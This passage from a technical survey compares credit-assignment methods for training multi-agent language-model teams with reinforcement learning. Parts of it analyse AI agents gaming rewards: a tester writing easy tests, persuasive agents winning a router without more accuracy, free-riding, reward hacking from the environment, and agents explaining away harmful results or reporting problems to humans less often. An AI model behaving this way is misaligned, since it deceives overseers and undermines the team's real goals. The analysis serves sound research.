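R_perf = 1 − B(k + 1, 2n − k + 2) / B(k + 1, n − k + 1)

where B is the beta function. For a fixed n, more successes always give a higher reward, so it ranks decisions as their success rates do. When n differs, it may not. A decision that succeeded in one of two runs gets 0.80, and a decision that succeeded in two of eight gets 0.90, although its success rate is half as high. The reward measures how certain it is that a decision can succeed at all, which favours decisions with many runs.

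The orchestrator also receives one reward for lower cost than the alternatives at the same point and another for well-formed plans that can run. Across seven benchmarks, Liu and colleagues report scores 0.7 to 3.8 points above the strongest competing methods.

Frozen subagents never get better at their part of the work. If the developer later gives them the orchestrator's newly trained weights, the orchestrator will be working with different subagents from the ones it learned to direct.

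### Adding a subtask reward

Many designers mix the team outcome with a score for each agent's own part. Among the 84 works that Zhang collected up to May 2026, 15 use a hybrid reward of some kind and 10 a purely shared one. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *STRONGER-MAS*, use

r_i = α r_team + r_i,local

with both rewards between 0 and 1, and α set to 1 without tuning. In their programming team, a coder writes a program and a tester writes a test for it, and the two revise their work until they agree or run out of turns. The team reward is the share of a fixed set of reference tests that the program passes. The coder's local reward is mostly the same number, so it can hardly conflict with G. The tester's local reward is the rate at which a correct reference program passes its tests.

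A test that accepts every program earns the tester the full reward, because a correct program passes it. Zhao and colleagues' tester must supply an input and the expected output, so its tests can't accept every program, but it can still choose an input so easy that almost any program handles it.

Whether the tester gains from doing so depends on α. Compare two messages that an agent might write, and let ΔG and Δl be the differences they make to the team reward and the local reward. The mixture changes by α ΔG + Δl. If ΔG and Δl have the same sign, every positive α gives the right ranking. If the local reward rises while the team reward falls, the mixture also falls only if

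α > Δl / |ΔG|

For the mixture to be factored, α must exceed the largest such ratio over all pairs of messages in all situations the agent meets. The strict definition also requires the local reward to be equal whenever G is equal, but an agent that breaks such a tie doesn't harm the team.

Suppose that a demanding test helps the coder find its bugs and raises the team reward from 0.5 to 0.7. The tester gets the expected output of a demanding test right only 60% of the time, so its average local reward is 0.6. With an easy test it is always right, so its local reward is 1. Switching to easy tests raises the local reward by 0.4 and lowers the team reward by 0.2. With α = 1, the tester's reward goes up by 0.2, and it learns to write easy tests. The switch lowers the tester's reward only if α is above 2.

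Other pairs of messages can require a much higher weight. If the team reward G is the fraction of 50 reference tests passed, an agent could gain 0.4 in local reward while the program fails one more test, so α would have to exceed 20. In a single run with N reference tests, any drop in G is at least 1/N and the local reward rises by at most 1, so an α above N is always enough. But the agent learns from averages over its partner's possible replies, and the average loss to the team can be smaller than 1/N, so no fixed α is certain to be safe.

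A high α also loses most of the benefit of the local reward. Suppose the team reward varies with a standard deviation of 0.4 for reasons unrelated to the tester, and the local reward has no noise. The table gives the number of times the tester must try each message before the gap between their mean rewards is twice its standard error.

| What the better message does | G alone | α = 1 | α = 3 | α = 10 |
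|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team +0.2, local +0.4 | 32 | 4 | 12 | 22 |
| Team +0.2, local −0.4 | 32 | Learns the worse message | 288 | 50 |

Where the two rewards agree, the local one makes learning eight times faster at α = 1. Where they conflict, an α just above the threshold gives the right ranking but makes learning nine times slower than with G alone, because the local reward cancels most of the signal. Kimi's schedule lowers λ to zero, which is the same as raising α without limit, so the agent gets the fast signal early and the right ranking late.

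Zhao and colleagues' algorithm may create a further problem for the tester. At each turn it draws four candidate messages from one agent, scores them against one another, and passes the best one on. All four follow from the same history, so the effect of earlier events cancels out in the comparison. Ordinary GRPO compared messages with different histories. With the larger of their two models, it lowered the programming team's score on the CodeContests benchmark from 17.6% to 10.3%, whereas the new grouping raised it to 18.1%.

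However, picking the best candidate immediately means scoring the tester's four tests before the coder has reacted to any of them. If the team reward at that point is the pass rate of the coder's current program, it is the same for all four tests and cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the average. The tester then learns only from its local reward, whatever α is. Zhao and colleagues' proof for this greedy choice assumes that a message with a higher immediate reward never has a lower long-term value, which is close to assuming that the reward is factored. An easy test is a counterexample to their assumption.

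An appendix to the paper describes a stricter tester reward that also includes a mutation score, the share of deliberately planted bugs that the tests catch. Easy tests would lose that part of the reward. The weights printed for this version add up to 1.8, but the paper's formula requires a total of 1, so it isn't clear exactly what reward the tester was trained on.

The programming teams improved, whatever the tester learned. On LiveCodeBench, training with separate weights for the two roles raised the smaller model's score from 19.0% to 24.0% and the larger model's from 28.0% to 33.1%. Both models scored about three points higher with separate weights than with shared weights. On a mathematics benchmark where the two roles overlap more, the smaller model did better with shared weights (39.6%) than with separate weights (35.2%).

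The local rewards may not have contributed much. In three planning games, Zhao and colleagues replaced the detailed rewards with a plain success signal for the team and a local check that each message was in the right format. A badly formatted message rarely helps the team, so this check hardly conflicts with G. Success fell from 96% to 93% in Sokoban and from 93% to 89% in a path-finding task, and stayed at 99.5% in Sudoku. The comparison did not include programming, where the local reward is most doubtful.

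### Judging each report

Subagents that do research often can't be checked against a reference program. *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses another language model to judge each subagent's report during training. The judge receives the question, the correct answer, the subagent's instructions, its report and the evidence it found, but not the team's final answer. It labels the report helpful, neutral or harmful, and the algorithm treats any label with a confidence below 0.8 as neutral.

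The label doesn't add to the reward. It decides which part of the team's advantage, A, reaches the subagent:

| Label | Subagent's credit |
|---|---|
| Helpful | A if positive, otherwise 0 |
| Neutral | A |
| Harmful | A if negative, otherwise 0 |

The algorithm then divides each subagent's credit by the number of subagents that received credit, so launching more subagents doesn't increase the total update. The orchestrator always receives A.

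A wrong label can withhold credit but can't turn positive credit negative in a single update. The gate can still give a worse style of report more credit on average than a better one. Suppose that A is +1 when the team succeeds and −1 when it fails, and that one style leads to success 60% of the time and is labeled neutral. Its average credit is +0.2. A second style leads to success only 40% of the time, but the judge labels it helpful. Under shared credit it would average −0.2. With the gate, its failures count as zero and it averages +0.4, so the subagent learns the worse style. Gated credit is therefore not factored in general, and it serves the team only to the extent that the judge is right about what helps.

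Duplicated work is a likely case. If an orchestrator's instructions overlap, two subagents may both research the easy half of a question and leave the other half unanswered, like two agents at site A. Each report can still be accurate and well supported. The judge is instructed to mark duplicated work neutral, but it sees at most two reports at a time, and when it grades a single report it doesn't see the others.

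The table compares four versions of Ling-3-Flash on BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts. The three reinforcement-learning variants start from a checkpoint trained on example transcripts. The last column counts tool calls per question along the longest chain, so a group of subagents working in parallel adds only the calls of the one that makes the most.

| Training | Correct answers | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Steps on the longest chain |
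|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 72.50% | 27.11% | 12.89% | 403 |
| Orchestrator only | 70.39% | 27.42% | 11.21% | 422 |
| Everyone, shared credit | 71.00% | 21.15% | 13.84% | 323 |
| Everyone, judged credit | 73.49% | 31.52% | 9.87% | 244 |

Judged credit scored 2.5 points higher than shared credit and produced a chain about a quarter shorter. It scored only one point higher than no reinforcement learning, so most of the improvement over the original model, which scored 58.0%, came before the reinforcement learning stage. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the differences in accuracy are weak evidence. The differences in chain length are much larger.

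### Evidence of free-riding and gaming

Wu and colleagues come closest to measuring free-riding under a shared reward. During joint training with shared credit, the share of helpful reports fell by 6 percentage points, the share that were neither helpful nor harmful rose from 60% to 65%, and the longest chain got shorter. The share of helpful reports hardly changed when the subagents were frozen, so the drop probably came from training them. This is the pattern we would expect from the "lazy agent" problem.

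Other explanations are possible. The orchestrator changed too, and worse instructions lead to worse reports. Noise in the credit could also have damaged the subagents' skills without teaching them to do less. The labels for judged credit need some caution because the same kind of judge was used in training and to produce the labels in the table. Some of the rise in helpful reports may therefore come from subagents learning what that kind of judge rates highly.

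In Avalon-M1, behaviour moved in the other direction. The share of runs that included a review of a teammate's work rose from 40% to 67% during training, although agents were rewarded for reviewing only through their share of the team's result. The work also became less evenly divided. Plans that split the building among several agents fell from 71% to 36%, and plans in which work passes from building to testing and review rose from 22% to 49%. In software teams with a lead engineer, the lead made twice as many productive tool calls as the other specialists. These patterns could reflect a sensible division of labour, or one agent doing most of the work while the others stay busy. Zarov and colleagues can't tell which from their comparison of runs, because they never removed an agent to see what changed.

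Some of this behaviour may be present before any training on rewards. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a single agent and a team of nine to each write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, but no program could do both. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. With two less capable models, the gap was between 1 and 5 points.

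Agents in a team kept to their assigned parts. They were less likely to test the whole program and more likely to ignore or explain away a harmful result. Making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, together with a written safety specification, eliminated these differences. A subtask reward would give agents a further reason to stay within their own parts. If the team outcome includes whatever might go wrong, rewarding it gives agents a reason to look beyond those parts.

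That condition matters because a factored reward is aligned only with what G measures. In Avalon-M1, agents continued to refuse harmful actions in nearly every test, but in two of three test scenarios they became less likely to report a problem to a human. Zarov and colleagues suggest this was because nothing in the training rewarded such reports, but they didn't test that explanation.

Evidence of agents gaming local rewards is thinner. The argument about easy tests follows from the reward's definition, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how demanding their tester's tests were before and after training. Gaming also isn't specific to local rewards. While preparing their training tasks, Zarov and colleagues found reward hacking, such as solutions that agents could recover from the environment. A shared reward protects the team from conflict between its members, but agents can still game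 it if G itself is easy to cheat.

### Shared reward or per-agent credit

With the plain shared reward, nine-agent teams improved steadily in *Avalon-M1*, but a research team in *From Delegation to Coordination* got slightly worse than its starting checkpoint. The amount of data may explain part of this difference. *Avalon-M1* compared 16 attempts at each task, and *From Delegation to Coordination* compared four. With four attempts, a single lucky one changes the group's average a lot, and every subagent in that attempt gets the credit. The starting points also differed. *Avalon-M1* began with a deliberately small set of examples, which left more to learn, while the research team began from a checkpoint already trained for delegated research, which noisy updates could more easily damage.

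The arguments for the shared reward are that it is simple and factored. It needs no judge, reference programs or weight α. More data reduces its noise, but does not correct a local reward that ranks messages wrongly. Sharing weights also makes the noise less harmful than the classical theory suggests, at least for skills that all the agents need.

The main objection to training subagents on the shared reward alone is that it takes too many long runs. Unlike a simulated StarCraft battle, a run of a language-model team can last five hours, and most developers can't do thousands of such runs per update. Training noise also grows with the number of agents that have different jobs, so the need for per-agent credit should be greatest in teams of a hundred or more. Nobody has yet published a controlled comparison of per-agent and shared rewards in teams that large.

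Judged credit has a better safeguard than a subtask reward because its errors can't outweigh the team's result in a single update, whereas a subtask reward with a low α can. Neither scheme is factored in general. A difference reward would be factored, but it needs a counterfactual result, which methods such as C3, CCPO and COSAC try to estimate.

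## Counterfactual credit for language-model subagents

A difference reward requires the score the team would have got if one agent had acted differently. COMA predicts that score with a critic, and the agents in the bar problem calculated it from a formula. Teams of language models work largely by reading and writing text, so a developer can get the score more directly by saving the text of a run, replacing any one message and letting the team finish the task again from there.

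### Replaying a run from one message

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, built a credit method called C3 on this idea. They divide a run into decision points, at each of which one agent reads its context and writes one message. The trace is the record of everything written so far. To credit an agent at one decision point, C3 takes four steps:

1. It plays a normal run and saves the trace up to that point, called the prefix.
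2. It samples n messages from the agent's current policy, all in reply to the same context.
3. For each message, it restores the prefix, inserts the message and lets the later agents finish the task c times. The average result estimates the message's value.
4. It subtracts the average value of the other n − 1 messages. The difference is the message's advantage.

Suppose n and c are both 4, and the four messages lead to success in 3, 1, 2 and 2 of their four runs. Their values are 0.75, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.5. The best message gets 0.75 minus the average value of the other three, which is +0.33. The worst gets −0.33, and the two in the middle get 0. PPO then makes the better messages more probable.

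C3 leaves each message out of its own baseline, so the subtracted term doesn't depend on that message. The credit is therefore a difference reward whose default action is some other message the agent might have written. On average, it ranks an agent's messages in the same order as the team objective G, evaluated after the later agents have replied.

The two-site game in which agent 2 moves second shows why the rest of the team has to run again when agent 1's choice changes. Agent 2 goes to site A unless agent 1 is already there, and otherwise stays home. Deleting agent 1 while holding agent 2's action fixed gave A, the worse choice, a higher reward than B. Under C3, agent 2 responds to each choice, so the team reward is 10 for A and 16 for B. If agent 1 chooses at random, the average is 13, and agent 1's expected credit is −3 for A and +3 for B.

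### What the trace has to contain

The main condition for C3's credit to be unbiased is that the saved record contains everything that can affect the rest of the run. Chen and colleagues' teams meet it because a fixed template builds every agent's prompt from the question and the earlier messages. The proof also requires that the alternative messages be sampled independently from the agent's own policy, and that the number of runs per message not depend on the results so far.

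In other systems, each component is recorded, resampled or hidden. Tool outputs, an agent's memory and the choice of who acts next are recorded if the trace includes them and the replay restores them. A random component is resampled if the replay draws it again from the same distribution, which adds noise but no bias. Anything else that affects the outcome is hidden state, and the proof's guarantee does not apply in that case.

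For example, suppose a team has to book a hotel with one room left, and C3 compares two messages. The first run takes the room, so the hotel is full for the second, and whichever message went second gets the lower score. More runs don't help, because restoring the text doesn't make the room available again.

Replays of pure text can also differ slightly from the original. Chen and colleagues cite work by Nils Matteson showing that a model that rereads a saved prefix can behave a little differently from one that continues without rereading it. These differences nearly average out to zero, so they mostly add noise.

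### How well replays rank messages

Chen and colleagues tested the credit on a team of two small language models that solve maths problems, a Reasoner that writes a plan and an Actor that writes the solution. At each decision point they estimated the values of four alternative plans, then compared the resulting order with a reference order based on 16 new runs per plan. They measured agreement by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

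With four runs per plan, C3's scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with a 16-run reference. Two independent 16-run references had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so C3 had little room to do better. A critic trained on the same kind of runs, from 400 other decision points, reached 0.29, and training it on two or four times as much data did not close the gap. The critic was a small text model, so a stronger one might rank plans better. A trained critic also needs no new runs to score a message.

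In longer chains of agents, the ranking becomes harder. If every message has the same number of runs, the noise in one advantage has a variance of

σ² n / (c (n − 1))

where σ² is the variance of the result once the message is fixed. For a task that succeeds half the time, σ² is 0.25, and with n = c = 4 the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.29. The formula contains no term for the number of agents, because earlier messages are the same in every run. Later agents still add noise through σ².

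The table illustrates this for the opening message of six teams. The signal is the variance of the messages' true values, and the noise is the variance of a four-run average. To measure reliability, Chen and colleagues split each message's four runs into two pairs and checked whether both pairs gave the same ranking of the messages.

| Team | Signal | Noise | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents in a chain | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.64 |
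| 3 agents in a chain | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.16 |
| 2 agents, two turns each | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.46 |
| Planner, 2 parallel solvers, integrator | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.28 |
| 5 agents in a chain | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.15 |
| 10 agents in a chain | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.01 |

When the chain grows from two agents to ten, the noise roughly doubles and the signal falls to about a twenty-fifth. In the ten-agent chain, the opening agent only restates the problem, and later agents can still see the original question, so a poor restatement does little harm. C3's credit for that message is still unbiased, but the alternative messages differ too little in value to rank reliably. By the same arithmetic, matching the two-agent chain's reliability would take roughly 230 runs per message instead of four. A designer would probably do better to use those runs on messages that matter more.

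### Training with C3

In the main training test, each method could finish eight runs per problem, with messages limited to 512 tokens. C3 sampled two plans and had the Actor write four solutions to each, while the other methods used eight separate runs. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, C3 averaged 82.8% over five training runs, compared with 74.5% for MAGRPO, which uses shared credit, and 69.3% for MAPPO. The gap between C3 and MAGRPO was not statistically significant on the other three benchmarks, two of which were too easy to separate the methods and one of which had only 30 problems.

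C3's eight-point lead over MAGRPO on MATH500 almost disappeared with a limit of 2,048 tokens instead of 512. C3 scored 89.5% and MAGRPO 89.0%, while the untrained model already scored 88.5%. Much of the original lead may therefore come from teaching the agents to finish within 512 tokens. Chen and colleagues trained only one model per method with the longer limit, and MAGRPO's figure comes from step 250, before its training broke down and its score fell to 1.9%.

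C3 also used fewer tokens (120 million) than MAPPO (192 million) or MAGRPO (214 million). Generating two plans with four solutions each takes 10 messages, while eight separate runs take 16. This saving is easy to get in a chain of two agents because the same eight solutions provide credit for both the Reasoner and the Actor.

### Removing an agent

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* uses a simpler counterfactual. Its method, CCPO, trains a Thinker that writes out its reasoning and a Solver that reads it and answers. During training, the Solver also answers each question alone, and the Thinker's raw credit is

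R_joint − R_solo

If each result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the credit is +1 when the team succeeds and the lone Solver fails, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 when the two results match.

Removing an agent gives its teammates a prompt they would not normally see. Chen and colleagues prove that this can shift the credit by an amount that more runs don't reduce. Let Q(a) be the expected result after message a, V the average of Q over the messages the agent might write, and Q(∅) the expected result without the agent. The credit from removal differs from the advantage that C3 estimates by

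[Q(a) − Q(∅)] − [Q(a) − V] = V − Q(∅)

The right-hand side doesn't contain *a*, so the credit for every message at a decision point shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of the messages stays the same. In the game where agent 2 moves second, removing agent 1 gives a score of 10. Agent 1's credit is therefore 0 for A and 6 for B, each 3 more than with C3.

Chen and colleagues measured the shift at the opening decision point of a three-agent team on 150 questions. At the 52 points where the opening message mattered most, the shift had an average size of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Positive and negative shifts nearly cancelled, so the signed average was only +0.02. Shifts of this size could mislead a designer who compares credit between agents, for example to decide which agent to drop.

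Subtracting the solo score does little to bias the Thinker's training, because a baseline that doesn't depend on the agent's message doesn't change the average update. But it may not help much either. GRPO already subtracts the average reward over several runs on the same question, so a constant solo score would cancel. CCPO instead samples a new solo answer for each run and passes the credit through a function that squashes large values. Apart from that function, the Thinker receives the shared reward plus random variation from the solo answers. If the team and the lone Solver each succeed half the time, this doubles the variance of the raw signal from 0.25 to 0.5. The CCPO paper proves that subtracting the solo score reduces noise when it is a better baseline than zero, but GRPO's group average is usually better than zero too.

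### The Solver's reward

CCPO can't calculate the Solver's contribution by removal, because without a Solver there is no answer. The Solver's reward is instead

r = g z_joint + (1 − g) z_solo

where z_joint and z_solo are the two results rescaled by their running averages, and g is a number between 0 and 1 that rises when the Thinker has been helpful. This isn't a difference reward, because the formula subtracts no counterfactual score and instead adds the Solver's own result to the team's.

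How that affects learning depends on which answers the reward trains. If it trains only the answer given in the team run, the solo term just adds noise, because the solo result comes from a separate sample that doesn't depend on that answer. The reward still ranks the team answers correctly on average. If the reward also trains the solo answer, z_solo acts as a subtask reward for working without the Thinker. The Solver could then learn to rely less on the Thinker, which may make it more robust but isn't what G measures.

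The table gives the accuracy of four models, in percent, with GRPO as the training algorithm.

| Model | MATH500, shared reward | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, shared reward | AMC23, CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

CCPO did better on MATH500 with all four models, by 1.0 to 2.2 points, but each score has a standard error of about 2 points and comes from a single training run. AMC23 has only 40 questions, so the large differences there, which went both ways, are weak evidence. With another training algorithm, GSPO, CCPO scored 84.4% on MATH500 using Olmo 3 7B, compared with 87.0% for the shared reward. CCPO also needed more computation because of the solo answers.

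### Estimating credit from ordinary runs

Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, adapt the aristocrat utility to agents that act in a fixed order. Because later agents react to an agent's message, the sequential aristocrat utility keeps only the earlier messages fixed. The credit is

E[R | earlier messages and the agent's own] − E[R | earlier messages]

where R is the team's result. This is the same quantity that C3 estimates, but COSAC does not rerun anything for a real score. It fits a model to the results of ordinary runs, with one term for each agent's action:

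f(a) = φ_1(a_1) + … + φ_K(a_K)

A single regression gives all the φ values. An agent's credit has two parts. The direct effect is the φ of the agent's action minus the average φ over the actions it might have taken. The downstream effect is how much the agent's action changes the expected φ of the agents after it. To estimate the downstream effect, COSAC samples new replies from the later agents but scores them with f, so it needs no more real rewards.

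The two-site game, with A worth 10 and B worth 6, shows both parts of the credit. Suppose agent 1 chooses at random, and agent 2 sees the choice and goes to the other site 80% of the time. In the regression, each agent's φ is 2 higher for A than for B, so agent 1's direct effect is +1 for A and −1 for B. But when agent 1 goes to A, agent 2 usually goes to B, which has the lower φ. The downstream effect is therefore −0.6 for A and +0.6 for B, and the total credit is +0.4 for A and −0.4 for B. These are the true values, because G averages 14.8 after A and 14.0 after B, which are 0.4 above and below its overall mean of 14.4.

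The additive model gives agent 2 credit with the wrong sign when agent 1 is at A. The true credit is −4.8 for following agent 1 there and +1.2 for going to B, but COSAC gives +1.6 for A and −0.4 for B, because agent 2's φ is higher for A wherever agent 1 is. Agent 2 would learn to follow agent 1 to A, which lowers the score from 16 to 10. Adding a term for each pair of actions would let the model reproduce the payoffs exactly and correct this.

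Deshmukh and colleagues ran a similar test, in which each agent chooses one of four actions. The team earns +1 if both choices are even or both are odd, and −1 otherwise. Regret, the reward lost during training compared with the best possible, was 0.104 with the shared reward, 0.144 with the additive model, and 0.084 when pair terms were added. However, the number of pair terms grows quickly, and ten agents with four actions each need 720.

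COSAC updates agents in the order they act. When it updates an agent, the later agents still have their old policies, so the algorithm can sample their replies without correcting for any agent's changes. HA-GRPO, a related method, corrects for earlier agents' changes by reweighting each run. These weights multiply from agent to agent, and their noise can grow exponentially with the number of agents already updated.

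The table compares regret in a simulated game in which every agent sees the earlier actions and picks one of four possible actions. Each method could evaluate the same number of team results.

| Method | 2 agents | 4 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward (MAGRPO) | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.125 |
| HA-GRPO | 0.119 | 0.142 | 0.253 |
| C3 | 0.244 | 0.255 | 0.273 |
| COSAC | 0.125 | 0.115 | 0.102 |

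The shared reward did slightly better than COSAC with two agents and worse with ten. C3 did badly because each replay used up part of the budget, leaving fewer updates. This doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues' results, because the replays in their two-agent team also served as training runs.

Two tests used language models. Four small models took turns answering ten science questions, which Deshmukh and colleagues chose because the models initially disagreed on them. When the team earned a reward only for agreeing on the correct answer, its average reward during training was 0.721 with COSAC and 0.663 with MAGRPO. When the reward depended on individual correctness, MAGRPO's final score was slightly higher.

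In the other test, a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finalizer wrote short programs. Because these agents wrote messages instead of choosing among four actions, COSAC converted each message into a vector that represents its meaning, grouped similar vectors, and included pair terms for the groups. Its average training reward was 0.948, against 0.867 for MAGRPO, a 61% reduction in regret. But one of the ten tasks accounted for 81% of the gain in reward, and without that task COSAC's regret was 24% lower than MAGRPO's. Across all ten, COSAC did better than MAGRPO on four tasks, worse on four and equally well on two. Both tests measured reward on the tasks used in training, so they show faster learning but not better performance on new tasks.

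Grouping also limits how precisely COSAC can assign credit. Two nearly identical reports may land in the same group and get the same credit even if one contains a wrong figure. Because COSAC learns only from the shared scores, Bagnell and Ng's lower bound still applies to it in the worst case.

### When the system uses only one agent's answer

Some systems have several agents answer the same question and use a router to pick one answer. A designer might reward only the agent whose answer is picked. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) proves that this winner-take-all reward is biased. It trains each agent to increase its own expected reward, and the bias equals the reward the agent takes from its competitors.

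Suppose agent 1 is right half the time and agent 2 is right 90% of the time. If the router picks agent 1 in 20% of cases, the system is right 82% of the time. If agent 1 learned to sound more convincing without being right more often, and the router then picked it in 80% of cases, its average reward would rise from 0.1 to 0.4 while the system's accuracy would fall to 58%. Like the per-site reward, winner-take-all gives agent 1 credit for value the team would have had anyway.

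A reward that subtracts the score the system would get without agent 1 avoids this problem. Agent 2 alone would be right 90% of the time, so agent 1's reward falls from −0.08 to −0.32 as agent 1 becomes more convincing. This drop of 0.24 equals the drop in the system's accuracy.

Like COMA's baseline, contribution signals of this kind can help only by reducing noise. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that the noise in the update has three parts: a minimum that no baseline can remove, the distance between the chosen baseline and the best one, and the error in estimating the signal. The solo answers in CCPO add to the estimation error.

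They tested this in a preregistered experiment that trained teams of Llama 3.2 3B agents on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. With three agents, no signal was clearly better than another. With nine, agents learned faster from a contribution signal than from the shared reward, and tolerated a learning rate twice as high. We would expect this if the main problem with a shared reward is noise from teammates, because that noise grows with the size of the team.

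### Shapley values

According to Chen and colleagues, SHARP (2026) credits language-model agents by their Shapley values. An agent's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over every order in which the agents could join. Chen and colleagues also describe a 2025 proposal by Yang and colleagues that uses a judge's scores to divide each agent's Shapley share among its messages.

Shapley credit is not always factored. One example is the two-site game with site B worth 4 instead of 6 and agent 1's partner at site A.

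| Agent 1's site | Adds if it joins first | Adds if it joins second | Shapley value | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 14 |

Agent 1 gets more for going to A, although the team scores 4 less. When agent 1 joins second, the value it adds is the difference reward with "stay home" as the default, which ranks the sites correctly. The error comes from the order in which agent 1 joins first, where it gets 10 for visiting A as if its partner weren't there.

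For two agents, the Shapley value is

½ G + ½ v(agent 1 alone) − ½ v(agent 2 alone)

where v is the score a part of the team would get without the rest. The last term doesn't depend on agent 1's action. The other two form a mixture of a team reward and a local reward with equal weight, which is α = 1 in Zhao and colleagues' formula. Going to A instead of B raises the local reward by 6 and lowers G by 4, so α would have to be above 1.5. In larger teams, G has even less weight. Only one order in n puts agent 1 last, so with ten agents the real team's score has a weight of 1/10. The rest depends on smaller teams that never actually worked together, and an exact calculation could need the scores of more than 1,000 of them.

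Rewarding agent 1 with its Shapley value can also teach it the worse action. If its partner goes to A 75% of the time, the team objective G averages 11 when agent 1 goes to A and 11.5 when it goes to B, but agent 1's Shapley value averages 6.25 for A and 3.5 for B.

Ben-Gal and Tong show that deleting agents causes the problem. When the counterfactual deletes the missing agents, only the contribution of the agent that joins last is guaranteed to give the right average update. If the counterfactual instead averages over the messages the missing agents might have written, every contribution gives the right average update, and so does the Shapley value calculated from them. Even this version need not be factored on every run. If the partner goes to A only 25% of the time, agent 1's credit when the partner does go there is still 1.25 higher for A than for B. But A is the better choice on average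 against such a partner, and the average update correctly favours it.

### Sharing the luck between two runs

Two replays can end differently because of the message under test or because of chance later in the run. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) introduces TWICE, a method that removes much of that chance. A language model can choose its next token by adding a random number to the score of every possible token and taking the highest total. TWICE saves these numbers from the original run and reuses them after replacing a decision. If the replacement hardly changes the model's scores, the model writes the same text as before, and the two results are equal.

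Each random number is tied to a turn, a line and a position in that line, so a replacement of a different length doesn't shift the random numbers used in the rest of the run. The method needs deterministic tools. In the experiments, a search over a fixed copy of Wikipedia always returned the same pages for the same query.

The credit is unbiased however closely the two runs match, because each run on its own is an ordinary sample from the model. Its variance is 1 − ρ times what it would be with independent runs, where ρ is the correlation between the two results. Suppose one decision leads to success 55% of the time and the other 45%. The gap is twice its standard error after about 198 pairs of independent runs, or about 79 pairs if ρ is 0.6.

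Surio and colleagues trained a single agent to answer questions by searching, so their results don't cover credit between teammates. On seven sets of questions, the smaller of their two models averaged 42.7% with TWICE. An earlier method that replays decisions with independent randomness reached 40.3% with the same number of tokens, and GRPO reached 37.4%. Doubling GRPO's usual number of tokens raised its score only to 38.1%. TWICE gave 6.9% of decisions credit with the wrong sign, compared with 21.7% for independent replays.

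The same trick might help C3 most with messages that have small effects, such as the opening message of a ten-agent chain, because these messages need the most runs and their replays stay closest to each other. But the other agents in a team read the new message and may phrase everything after it differently, which would weaken the match between replays.

### Long tasks and changing environments

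The main language-model experiments with these methods used short tasks that a program can check. C3 trained teams of two and three agents on maths problems, and CCPO trained pairs. COSAC's teams of four answered multiple-choice questions and wrote short programs, while Ben-Gal and Tong's agents solved school maths. TWICE's agent could search at most four times per question. None of these tasks resembles a five-hour run like Avalon-M1's, in which agents share files and messages.

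Counterfactual credit can take a lot of compute. In a chain of 50 messages of equal length, running four alternatives four times each at every message generates about as much text as 400 full runs, even when each replay covers only the later messages. By comparison, Avalon-M1 used 16 attempts per task. A developer could reduce the compute by crediting only some of the messages. TWICE replays a decision more often when the result is likely to change and the rest of the run takes little compute, and it adjusts the credit to keep it unbiased. Early messages in a long chain take a lot of compute to replay, and the ten-agent chain suggests that some of them matter little.

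The environment is harder to restore. A developer can copy a code repository and its files and restore them for every replay. Saved web pages help only if the new run visits the same pages, and a different message may send an agent elsewhere. Other people, live services and anything the agents buy, book or send are hidden state. When agents work in parallel under a time limit, message timing is also hidden state. The result can depend on which message arrived first, so a replay would have to restore the timing as well as the text.

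COSAC avoids replaying the environment by using its fitted model to score imagined continuations. But its analysis assumes that each agent acts once, and in a long task later agents would need tool results that only the environment can provide. Deshmukh and colleagues leave multi-step tasks to future work.
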